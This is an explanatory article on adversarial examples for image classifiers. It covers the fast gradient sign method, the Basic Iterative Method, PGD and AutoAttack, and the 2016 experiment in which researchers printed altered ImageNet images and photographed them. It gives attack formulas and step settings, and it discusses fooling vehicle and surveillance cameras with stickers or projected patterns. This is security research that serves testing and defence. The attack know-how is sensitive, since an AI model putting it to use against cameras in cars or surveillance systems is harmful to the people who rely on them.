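# Iterative adversarial attacks and the gap between digital inputs and physical sensors

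## What changes when an attack must pass through a sensor?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong output. The familiar cases are photographs that the model labels wrongly even though a person notices little or no change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, but the practice is older. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts adversarial examples as "evasion attacks", meaning attacks on a model already in service, and its history of them includes 2004 work on getting spam past simple filters.

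Researchers often test such attacks by feeding the altered numbers directly to the model. Attackers can't do this with many deployed systems. A car's driving software gets its images from a camera and a voice assistant gets its sound from a microphone, so any attack must pass through the sensor first. A 2016 paper mainly about this obstacle introduced the Basic Iterative Method, a standard way of computing adversarial examples.

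### Pixels, loss and gradients

A computer stores a photograph of a stop sign as a grid of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has a red, a green and a blue intensity, each between 0 and 255 (Farias and Ramakrishnan, 2024, *Deep Learning for Computer Vision*). An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for neural networks, therefore contains 150,528 numbers.

A classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this by combining the pixel values with a large set of stored numbers, called weights, to compute a score for every label. A last operation, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. For a clear photograph of a stop sign, the label "stop sign" might get a probability of 0.9.

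The loss measures how wrong that output is. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label:

J(X, y) = −log p(y | X)

Here X is the image and y is its true label. The loss rises from about 0.1 to about 4.6 as the probability the model assigns to the true label falls from 0.9 to 0.01. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is a list of 150,528 slopes, one for each number in the image. The attacker can see from each slope whether raising that number a little would raise or lower the loss, and how fast.

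Training relies on gradients too, but it changes something else. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set the two procedures side by side. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on given images. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The difference between the altered image and the original is the perturbation, δ. With no limit on δ the attacker could simply swap in a photograph of a cow, so the usual problem has a bound:

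maximise J(X + δ, y), with no entry of δ larger than ε in either direction

If ε is 8, a red value of 200 can be changed to anything from 192 to 208. The Basic Iterative Method looks for a good δ by taking many small steps guided by the gradient and clipping the result to stay within the bound after each one.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such a small change can matter, using a simple model that computes a weighted sum of the pixel values. If the model has n weights of average size m, and the attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε × m × n because every change pushes it the same way. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. When the weights are equal in size, the aligned change moves the sum about √n times as far as a typical random one, or about 388 times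 for 150,528 weights. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tied ε, the limit on how much an attack may change each pixel value, to the precision of the sensor. An ordinary digital image stores 8 bits per value, so it discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. They reasoned that a sensible classifier should give the same answer for two images that differ by less than the sensor or file format can record. Most later attacks that used this bound altered digital images directly and did not involve a sensor.

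### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack on a stop sign succeeds if the model outputs any other label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular label, such as "speed limit". The distinction matters because a car that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign would drive differently from one that mistakes it for a speed limit sign.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the model's architecture and weights, so they can compute the gradient exactly. This assumption is generous to the attacker, but NIST says the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, they have neither weights nor gradients. Some black-box attackers can still send the model inputs and see its outputs, while others have no access before the attack. Grey-box attackers fall in between. For example, they may know the architecture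 but not the weights.

An attacker without access to a model's gradients can use another model's, because an adversarial example made for one model often fools a second. Szegedy and colleagues reported this effect, called transfer, in 2013, both between networks with different designs and between networks trained on different data. An attacker who can query the target can also train a substitute on the target's outputs, then run a white-box attack on the substitute.

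Transfer is unreliable. The share of adversarial examples that also fool a second model ranges from a few percent to almost all, depending on the two models and the data, according to Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. Transfer is still the main way to attack commercial systems whose weights are secret. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes how attackers currently target chat models that accept images. They compute the perturbation on an openly available model such as CLIP, which links pictures with text, and then try it on the closed model. Existing targeted attacks of this kind have had limited success against the most advanced models.

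### Two threat models

A threat model states what the attacker can do. In the digital threat model, the attacker writes the exact numbers that enter the neural network. That is realistic for a web service that accepts uploaded image files. For the stop sign, it means the attacker already has access to the car's computer. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) inserted perturbations on small research vehicles immediately before the network, after the software had cropped and rescaled the camera frame. They acknowledge that an attacker must first compromise the vehicle's software to do this.

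From there the attacker can compute a new perturbation for each frame and alter any pixel, including the sky and road around the sign. The same access would let the attacker overwrite the steering commands directly, so it is unclear why they would perturb the images instead. Nguyen and colleagues include both attacks in their set.

In the physical threat model, the attacker controls only an object, a light or a sound, which a sensor turns into numbers. For example, someone might put stickers on a stop sign or project a pattern onto it. The pixel values then depend on the camera's angle, the weather and other conditions the attacker doesn't control. A printed pattern also has to work on every frame, because the attacker can't reprint it as the car approaches. But the attacker doesn't have to keep the changes within a small ε. A patch, meaning a visible pattern confined to one area, can change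 its pixels as much as the ink allows, and passers-by may mistake it for graffiti.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) sorts physical attacks on cameras by whether the attacker changes the scene, shines light during the attack, or alters the camera itself. Attacks with light alone have used projectors, laser beams, shadows and reflections, and *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) applies this approach to models that combine images with text.

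The digital and physical threat models share most of their mathematics. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) states that digital attacks assume access that is hard to get in the real world, but that they are still the basis for physical attacks. An attacker who wants to alter a stop sign, for example, will usually optimise a pattern on a computer before printing it.

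### From the sign to the brakes

Roughly ten stages lie between that computed pattern and the car's behaviour. The description of the camera below mostly follows *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of security research on vehicle cameras. Manufacturers divide the work differently, so the order of the stages is typical rather than universal.

1. Fabrication. A printer turns the numbers into ink on vinyl or paper. Inks cannot match every colour on a screen, and the finest detail may run together.
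2. Lighting. A camera records photons, so the same red paint gives high values in sunshine and low ones in shade.
3. Viewpoint. The car sees the sign from the side of the road and from a changing distance. For a camera 640 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a sign 75 centimetres across covers about 14 pixels at 30 metres and 83 pixels at 5 metres.
4. Optics. One or more lenses focus the light, and any blur mixes neighbouring parts of the pattern.
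5. Sensor. The light-sensitive elements cannot tell colours apart, so a mosaic of tiny filters lies over them. The most common layout repeats a block of one red, one blue and two green filters, which means that each element measures only one of the three colours.
6. Conversion to digital values. A circuit reads out the analogue measurements and rounds them to whole numbers. Many sensors read line by line, so a moving car records the top and bottom of the sign at slightly different moments.
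7. Image processing. A dedicated processor estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from the neighbours. It usually reduces the number of bits per value, and it may also remove noise, correct colours and compress the picture.
8. Resizing. Software crops and scales the frame to the size that the model expects. In the vehicles that Nguyen and colleagues used, it discards the top half of a 640 by 480 frame and scales the rest to 224 by 224. A stop sign in that top half would never reach the network at all.
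9. Model. In a car this is normally an object detector, which has to find the sign in the frame as well as label it.
10. The software that acts on the output. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, divide it into tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, planning, which decides that the car should stop, and control, which works the brakes.

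A digital attack enters between stages 8 and 9, whereas a doctored sign has to remain effective through every stage from stage 1 onwards. Software near the end of the chain can also adjust the exposure of the camera near its beginning, so the same sign may come out brighter or darker a moment later.

Kühr and colleagues complain that much security research alters the model's input or designs patterns for the outside world, the two ends of this chain, and overlooks the camera's processing in between. Stage 10 is also easy to leave out. Fooling the detector on single frames is component-level success, but it does not guarantee system-level success, which here means making the car drive past the stop line, because a tracker can keep track of a sign through a few frames in which the detector missed it.

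### The question as posed in 2016

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, observed that all earlier work on adversarial examples for neural networks had assumed an attacker who could supply the model's input directly. That assumption suits spam filters and malware detectors, where attack and defence both take place inside computers, but not robots, surveillance cameras or phone apps that recognise images and sounds, where the attacker cannot set individual pixel values. To test whether adversarial examples would still work on a system that perceives the world through sensors, they printed altered images and photographed the prints.

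"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" (2016) made a narrow claim to novelty. It acknowledged earlier physical attacks on machine learning, including sounds that phones took for voice commands but people could not understand, and photographs of an authorised user held up to a face-recognition camera. The most similar work was a 2016 study by Sharif and colleagues, who printed patterned glasses frames to defeat face recognition. They could change only the pixels on the frames, but they could change those heavily, and they tuned the pattern to survive printing and photography. "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" instead changed every pixel slightly and made no allowance for the camera.

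Reasoning alone could not settle whether a perturbation would still work after passing through a sensor. A perturbation of a few levels per pixel is fitted to exact values, and the stages before the model change most of those values, often by more than ε, which suggests that its effect should vanish. But by the weighted-sum argument, random noise with an average of zero adds nothing to the sum on average, so a grainy photograph can leave the effect largely intact. Changes that are not random are a greater threat. Blur averages a raised pixel with its lowered neighbour, and a shift of one pixel pairs each change with the wrong weight. The camera and the model together form a different function from the model alone, so whether the attack carries over is another question about transfer.

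The risk to a car's vision system depends partly on whether small perturbations still work after passing through a camera. If they don't, attacks are mostly a software security problem. If they do, someone with a printer and no access to the car may be able to cause an error. In that case, we should take literally the concern in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) that stickers or paint could make a vehicle mistake a stop sign for a "yield" sign.

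In surveillance, a detector's output may trigger a recording or an alert, and a tracker uses it to follow a person across dozens of frames. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, therefore warn that a pattern that hides someone in one frame may achieve little if the system recovers the person's identity over time. Robots act on what they perceive, and Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, trace how one misclassified object can lead to faulty reasoning, then an unsafe plan, and finally a movement that injures someone.

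## How does the Basic Iterative Method work?

The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) repeats an older one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), or fast method for short. BIM is easiest to follow if we start by deriving that step.

### One step: the fast method

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast method by treating the loss as a straight-line function of the pixel values. Under that approximation, each pixel value adds its slope times its change:

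J(X + δ, y) ≈ J(X, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The numbers g₁ to gₙ are the gradient, and δ₁ to δₙ are the changes that make up the perturbation. The attacker wants the largest possible total within the limit ε. Each change appears in only one term, so the attacker can deal with the terms one at a time. A positive slope calls for a change of +ε and a negative slope for −ε. Together these choices give the fast method:

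X_adv = X + ε · sign(∇J(X, y))

Here ∇J(X, y) is the gradient, and the sign function turns positive slopes into 1, negative slopes into −1 and zero slopes into 0. A pixel value with a tiny slope therefore moves as far as one with a steep slope. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker gains nothing by changing one value less than the limit allows.

The fast gradient sign method takes one forward pass through the network to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a photograph of a panda, which the classifier GoogLeNet had labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence. After they changed each pixel value by about one level, GoogLeNet labelled the photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

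For some simple models, the approximation behind the fast method causes no error that matters. Logistic regression passes a single weighted sum through a fixed curve, so the fast method finds the most damaging perturbation that the limit allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at a quarter of the full pixel range, its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on attacked ones. In a deep network, however, the slopes change as the pixels change, so a prediction based on the slopes at the original image can be badly wrong by the end of a large step.

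### Many steps: BIM

Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single step of size ε with several steps of a smaller size α, and computed a new gradient before each one:

X₀ = X

Xₙ₊₁ = Clip{Xₙ + α · sign(∇J(Xₙ, y))}

X₀ is the unaltered image X, and Xₙ is the image after n steps. The formula uses the gradient at Xₙ, whereas the fast method uses only the gradient at X.

The Clip function pulls back any pixel value that has moved too far. For a single value it is:

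Clip{X′} = min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}

X′ is the value after the step and X is the original value. The inner part raises X′ if it has fallen below 0 or below X − ε. The outer part lowers it if it has risen above 255 or above X + ε. With ε = 8, for example, an original value of 250 must stay between 242 and 255. The limits are always calculated from the original image, so the total change can't exceed ε however many steps the attacker takes.

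Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 5 steps at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. They chose this rule by judgement. A pixel value needs at least ε steps of size 1 to reach the edge of its range, but each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Steps of size 1 also keep the pixel values whole numbers, so the attacker can save the result as an ordinary image file without rounding.

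### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, both far from 0 and 255. The attacker changes them by a and b, with ε = 4, and the loss changes by:

J = a + 2b − ab

The slope for a is 1 − b and the slope for b is 2 − a. At the original image both changes are zero, so the gradient is (1, 2). Both slopes are positive, so the fast method raises both values by 4. The straight-line approximation gives a gain in loss of 4 + 8 = 12. The actual change at (4, 4) is 4 + 8 − 16 = −4, so the attack has lowered the loss and made the model more confident of the right answer.

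BIM takes min(8, 5) = 5 steps with α = 1:

| Step | Position (a, b) | Gradient (1 − b, 2 − a) | Signs | New position | New J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | (+1, +1) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, +1) | (1, 2) | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 2) | (−1, 1) | (−1, +1) | (0, 3) | 6 |
| 4 | (0, 3) | (−2, 2) | (−1, +1) | (−1, 4) | 11 |
| 5 | (−1, 4) | (−3, 3) | (−1, +1) | (−2, 5), which clips to (−2, 4) | 14 |

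The fast method fails because of the −ab term. Once b is above 1, raising a lowers the loss, but the gradient at (0, 0) doesn't reflect this. BIM computes a new gradient at (1, 2), where the slope for a is negative, so it lowers a from then on. At the last step, b is already at its limit of 4, so clipping returns it from 5 to 4 while a continues to fall.

The best perturbation is (−4, 4), where J = 20. BIM does not reach it in five steps but would with two more. With larger steps of α = 4, BIM would instead move from (0, 0) to (4, 4), where both slopes are negative, then back to (0, 0), and repeat this forever.

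### Aiming for the least likely class

BIM makes the true label less probable without specifying which label replaces it. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, including several similar breeds of dog, so an attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues wanted more striking errors, so they also made a targeted version, the least-likely-class method.

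The attacker first finds y_LL, the class to which the model gives the lowest probability for the unaltered image. Each step then moves the image towards that class:

Xₙ₊₁ = Clip{Xₙ − α · sign(∇J(Xₙ, y_LL))}

The formula uses the loss for y_LL instead of the true label, and the minus sign in front of α means that each step raises the probability of y_LL. The step size, number of steps and clipping are the same as in BIM. In a well-trained classifier, the least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack might cause an image of a dog to be classified as an aeroplane.

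### Results on 50,000 images

Kurakin and colleagues compared the three methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ε between 2 and 128. They attacked Inception v3, a neural network that classifies images, and gave it the altered pixel values directly. They measured top-1 accuracy, which is how often the model's first choice is the true label, and top-5 accuracy, which is how often the true label is among its first five choices.

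The fast method roughly halved top-1 accuracy at ε = 2, the smallest limit tested. Accuracy then stayed at about the same level up to ε = 32 and fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128, by which point the noise also made the pictures unrecognisable to people. The two-pixel example has a similar problem, since a fast step of 1 or 2 gains 2, a step of 3 gains nothing and a step of 4 hurts the attack. In a real image, presumably some of the changes help the attacker and others backfire as the step grows.

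BIM produced better adversarial images than the fast method up to about ε = 48, but raising ε further brought no improvement. The least-likely-class method made the model misclassify most images even at small ε. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at 16 or below in their later experiments because people see perturbations of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) gave exact figures for an Inception v3 network on the same 50,000 images. They also tested an attack that takes a single step of size ε towards the least likely class.

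| Attack | Measure | Unaltered | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | top-1 | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step towards the least likely class | top-5 | 94.0% | 60.0% | 55.6% | 55.1% | 57.2% |
| BIM | top-1 | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| BIM | top-5 | 94.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% | 30.2% | 28.8% |
| Least-likely-class method | top-1 | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
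| Least-likely-class method | top-5 | 94.1% | 49.3% | 18.8% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

The reported top-1 error rate under the fast method was 63% to 69% for ε between 2 and 32, which means accuracy was 31% to 37%. BIM reduced top-1 accuracy only a little more than one-step attacks did. It had a clearer advantage in top-5 accuracy, which at ε = 16 was 28.8% under BIM and 57.2% under a single step towards the least likely class. BIM often pushed the true label out of the top five, but only the combination of repeated steps and a target class brought top-1 accuracy close to zero.

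The loss function may be one reason for the gap. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Walking on the Edge* that the cross-entropy loss is mostly flat where the model is confident of the true label. Its gradient is therefore a poor guide out of that region. A targeted attack doesn't have this problem, because the loss for an improbable target class is steep from the start.

The table also shows that testing with only one attack can be misleading. At ε = 16, at least 25.2% of the images, or about 12,600, withstood BIM but not the least-likely-class method, so someone who ran only BIM would have counted them as safe.

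### Projected gradient descent and random starts

In 2026 researchers are more likely to mention projected gradient descent (PGD) than BIM, but the two attacks are nearly the same. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) described the repeated fast method as "essentially projected gradient descent", a standard technique for optimisation under constraints. PGD takes a gradient step and then moves the result to the nearest point that the constraints allow, which is called projection. When the constraints limit each pixel value separately, clipping gives that nearest point.

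The name PGD also covers attacks with other constraints. If the limit applies to the overall length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), projection shrinks the whole perturbation instead of clipping individual values. Zhang and colleagues list iterative FGSM, BIM and PGD as names for the same update under a per-pixel limit. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attack software, describes one extra option for PGD, which is to start from a random perturbation.

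With the random-start option on, the attack first adds a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value, then takes its steps from there. The attacker can repeat this from several random starting points and keep the most damaging result.

In the two-pixel example, the result can depend on the starting point. J reaches 20 at the best perturbation, (−4, 4), but it also has a lower peak of 12 at (4, −4). A run that starts at (3, −1) moves to (4, −2), then (4, −3), then (4, −4). The gradient there is (5, −2), which points past both limits, so the run can't go any further. An attacker who also starts a run at (0, 0) and allows enough steps will reach the higher peak.

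Mądry and colleagues looked for such peaks in real networks. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and five from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The runs ended at many different perturbations, about as far apart as random points would be, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

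Running PGD more times and for more steps found more failures. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on PGD examples to make it robust, then attacked it with ε at 0.3 of the pixel range. Its accuracy fell from 93.2% after one run of 40 steps to 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps, or about 390 more failures on the 10,000-digit test set. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, a similarly trained network had 56.1% accuracy against the fast method, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), random restarts help most attacks, especially against models trained for robustness.

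### Standard robustness tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers test a defence by attacking the model and measuring its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly. A weak attack can make robust accuracy look far too high. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on one-step adversarial examples. At ε = 16, it classified 73.9% of images correctly against the one-step attack used in training, but only 1.5% against the least-likely-class method.

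They also found that a network trained on fast-method examples can score higher on those examples than on clean images. They believe the single step alters the image so predictably that the network learns to infer the true label from the perturbation. They advised against using the fast method to measure robustness.

PGD is a stronger test, but it can also mislead. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified two causes. One is the fixed step size, which may be too large or too small for a given model. The other is the cross-entropy loss. If a model is extremely confident in the true label, the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. The sign function then returns 0, so the attack doesn't change the input.

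A defence can make the gradient vanish without making the model more robust. For example, multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 leaves its labels unchanged but pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant, which also left the labels unchanged, let PGD find many more adversarial examples.

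Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. This version of PGD starts with a large step and halves it when progress slows, then continues from the best image found so far.
- Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed at nine target classes in turn. The loss compares differences between the model's scores as a ratio, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect.
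- FAB, or Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries to the model and uses no gradients, so it can still work when the gradients are zero or misleading.

Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10 percentage points lower. They presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack.

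AutoAttack has since become the usual test, according to both *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). It is also the standard test for RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced in *RobustBench*. That paper's introductory example attacks one CIFAR-10 model on 50 images at ε = 8. The model still classifies 29 of them correctly under ordinary PGD and 26 under the two Auto-PGD attacks. In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench for this limit had 73.71% robust accuracy, so it still failed on more than a quarter of the images under AutoAttack.

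Practice varies, partly because the full test takes a lot of computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a reduced version that leaves out FAB, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and uses only a quarter of the test images. Some researchers still use PGD alone, which is the 2016 procedure with random starts added. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tested small networks this way on pictures of clothing, with 20 steps, a random start and three restarts, and counted the worst result for each image.

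### What a test can establish

If an attack finds a perturbation within ε that changes the model's answer, anyone with the model can confirm the failure by running the altered image through it. That test shows the failure only for those exact pixel values, and a photograph of the printed image would contain different ones.

If the attack fails on an image, a harmful perturbation may still exist that this attack, with these settings, could not find. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure. A better attack can lower this limit, but only a mathematical proof covering every allowed perturbation can show that the true figure is as high as the measured one. Some defences come with such proofs, but when Croce and Hein wrote in 2020, these defences were not yet competitive with adversarial training against large perturbations on datasets like CIFAR-10.

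Mądry and colleagues ran into this problem with their own MNIST network. When they limited the overall length of the perturbation, PGD found no adversarial examples, even at limits large enough to change which digit a person would see. An attack that used no gradients showed that the network was much more fragile. They suspected that the network's first layer, which had learned to turn grey pixels black or white, was keeping PGD from getting useful gradients.

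Passing AutoAttack does not guarantee that a defence is robust either. A 2019 checklist, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), recommends adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed one for a defence that gives every real class a dummy partner. The model is trained to put adversarial images into the dummy class, and the software then converts the dummy class back to the real one. An attack that only lowers the true class's score tends to push the image into that class's dummy partner, so the final answer is still correct.

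Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that lowers both scores at once. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the defence had 58.61% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 29.52% under their attack. The model was the same in both tests, so about half of its apparent robustness came from the choice of attack.

RobustBench accounts for this by accepting results from adaptive attacks and listing the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure. In April 2026, the second-ranked model had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an adaptive attack had reduced it to 73.10%.

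## What happened when adversarial images were printed and photographed?

Kurakin and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs with the fast method, BIM and the least-likely-class method. They printed the altered images beside the originals, photographed the sheets with a phone, and ran the photos through Inception v3, the network they had used to compute the perturbations.

### The procedure

The researchers printed the images on a Ricoh MP C5503 office printer at 600 dots per inch. Each sheet held several pairs of original and altered images, with a QR code in each corner. They photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5x phone, in normal indoor light, with the camera pointing roughly straight at the page. Software then found the four QR codes, used them to correct the perspective, and cropped out each image at its original size. If the software missed a code, they discarded the whole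 photo. This usually removed 3% to 6% of the images, and never more than 10%.

Kurakin and colleagues deliberately controlled the angle, distance and lighting only loosely, because small variations in them could ruin a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values. But they didn't seek out steep angles or poor light, so the conditions were much easier than on a road.

They tested each method at ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16, with two sets of 102 images for each combination. They chose the first set at random, to estimate how often an attack works when the attacker can't choose the image. For the second set, which they called prefiltered, they kept only images on which the digital attack had clearly worked. Inception v3 had to label the original correctly, leave the true label out of its top five answers for the altered version, and give its wrong answer a probability of at least 80%. A white-box attacker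 can run the same check before printing anything.

### The destruction rate

To measure the losses, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the model classifies correctly again after some transformation:

d = (original right, altered version wrong, photo of altered version right) ÷ (original right, altered version wrong)

Suppose a network labels eight of ten images correctly, and an attack fools it on five of those eight. The attacker prints and photographs the five altered images, and the network labels two of the photos correctly. The destruction rate is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%.

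The destruction rate excludes the other five images because the network misclassified two of them before the attack, and the attack failed on the remaining three. Even if the network misclassified a photo of one of those three, the rate would not change.

The formula also leaves out photos of the original images. Printing and photographing can themselves degrade a picture, so the network may misclassify a photo of an altered image even if the perturbation is gone. It therefore helps to compare the network's accuracy on photos of altered images with its accuracy on photos of the originals.

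The formula works with any transformation. Kurakin and colleagues also applied it to blur, noise and compression, and *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) used it to compare photos taken at several distances.

### Results on random images

The table gives top-1 results for the random images at ε = 16. "Damage" is the accuracy on originals minus the accuracy on altered images, in percentage points.

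| | Fast method | BIM | Least-likely-class method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals, digital | 85.3% | 81.4% | 79.4% |
| Accuracy on altered images, digital | 36.3% | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| Damage, digital | 49.0 | 53.0 | 78.4 |
| Accuracy on originals, photographed | 79.8% | 72.9% | 71.1% |
| Accuracy on altered images, photographed | 36.4% | 49.0% | 60.0% |
| Damage, photographed | 43.4 | 23.9 | 11.1 |
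| Destruction rate | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |

Printing and photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks. The least-likely-class method was the most effective on digital images but the least effective in photos, where it kept about a seventh of its effect. The basic iterative method (BIM) kept a little under half, and the fast method kept almost nine-tenths. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that photography destroys the perturbations from iterative methods more easily because they are subtler.

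"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" concludes that an attacker using the fast method at ε = 16 could expect the network to misread about two-thirds of the photos. That is correct, but the network also misread about a fifth of the photos of unaltered images, so the attack accounts for 43 percentage points of the 64% error rate.

In photos, the fast method did much more damage than BIM only at ε = 16. At ε = 8 the two did nearly the same damage, 21.6 and 21.5 points. At ε = 4 the fast method did 19.6 points and BIM did 15.7. The least-likely-class method did only 6.9 points of damage at ε = 8 and 1.0 at ε = 4, which is a single image out of about 100.

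### Why picking the best digital attacks backfired

One would expect the prefiltered images to survive better, since the network was so sure of its wrong answers. For the fast method they did. For both iterative methods the destruction rate went up, at every ε:

| Method | Images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method | random | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Fast method | prefiltered | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
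| BIM | random | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| BIM | prefiltered | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely-class method | random | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| Least-likely-class method | prefiltered | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

Kurakin and colleagues had not expected this. They attributed it to iterative methods often reaching very high confidence by subtly fitting many pixel values to one another, a fit that photography disrupts. The network's high confidence on one exact set of pixel values is then little evidence of how it will classify nearby ones. The fast method takes a single crude step, so if it fools the network with 80% confidence, the image presumably doesn't need a precise perturbation.

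They also observed that the iterative methods fooled the network on a smaller share of prefiltered photos than random ones. For BIM at ε = 16, the network misclassified 51.0% of the photos of altered random images and 40.0% of the prefiltered ones. This comparison is less convincing because the random set includes pictures that the network misclassifies even without an attack. Its error rate on photos of the original images was 27.1% for the random set and 6.7% for the prefiltered set, so BIM raised the error rate by 23.9 percentage points on random images and 33.3 on prefiltered ones. An attacker using BIM at this ε would therefore still gain by checking images before printing them, although more of the checked attacks would fail than the network's confidence suggests.

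### The phone app

Kurakin and colleagues also tested their prints on a model they had not used to compute the perturbations. They tried several printed images on the TensorFlow Camera Demo, a phone app that classifies whatever is in front of the camera. The app recognised an unaltered picture of a washing machine as a "washer" but mislabelled two altered versions. They filmed the demonstration and repeated it live at GeekPwn 2016, a hacking event.

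These perturbations had to transfer to a different model and survive the printer and camera, so the demonstration is closer to a real attack than the main experiment is. But Kurakin and colleagues didn't report how many prints they tried or how many failed, so the demonstration shows only that such an attack can work, not how often it does.

### How far to trust the numbers

Some of the destruction rates are based on about fifty images, because the formula counts only successful attacks. At ε = 16, the fast method's 12.5% corresponds to roughly 6 images out of 48, and BIM's 40.4% to roughly 20 out of 50. The 95% confidence intervals are about 6% to 25% and 28% to 54%. They don't overlap, so BIM's true rate is probably higher at ε = 16. At ε = 4, the rates are 46.7% and 52.4%, which are too close to show which method's true rate is higher.

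Each combination of method and ε also used its own random set of images, which adds noise to every comparison. The same Inception v3 network's accuracy on the unaltered digital files ranged from 71.6% to 85.3% across the twelve sets. BIM at ε = 4 cut accuracy to 12.7% on its set, compared with 28.1% when Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested it on 50,000 images. Running every attack on the same 102 images would have removed this problem without any extra printing.

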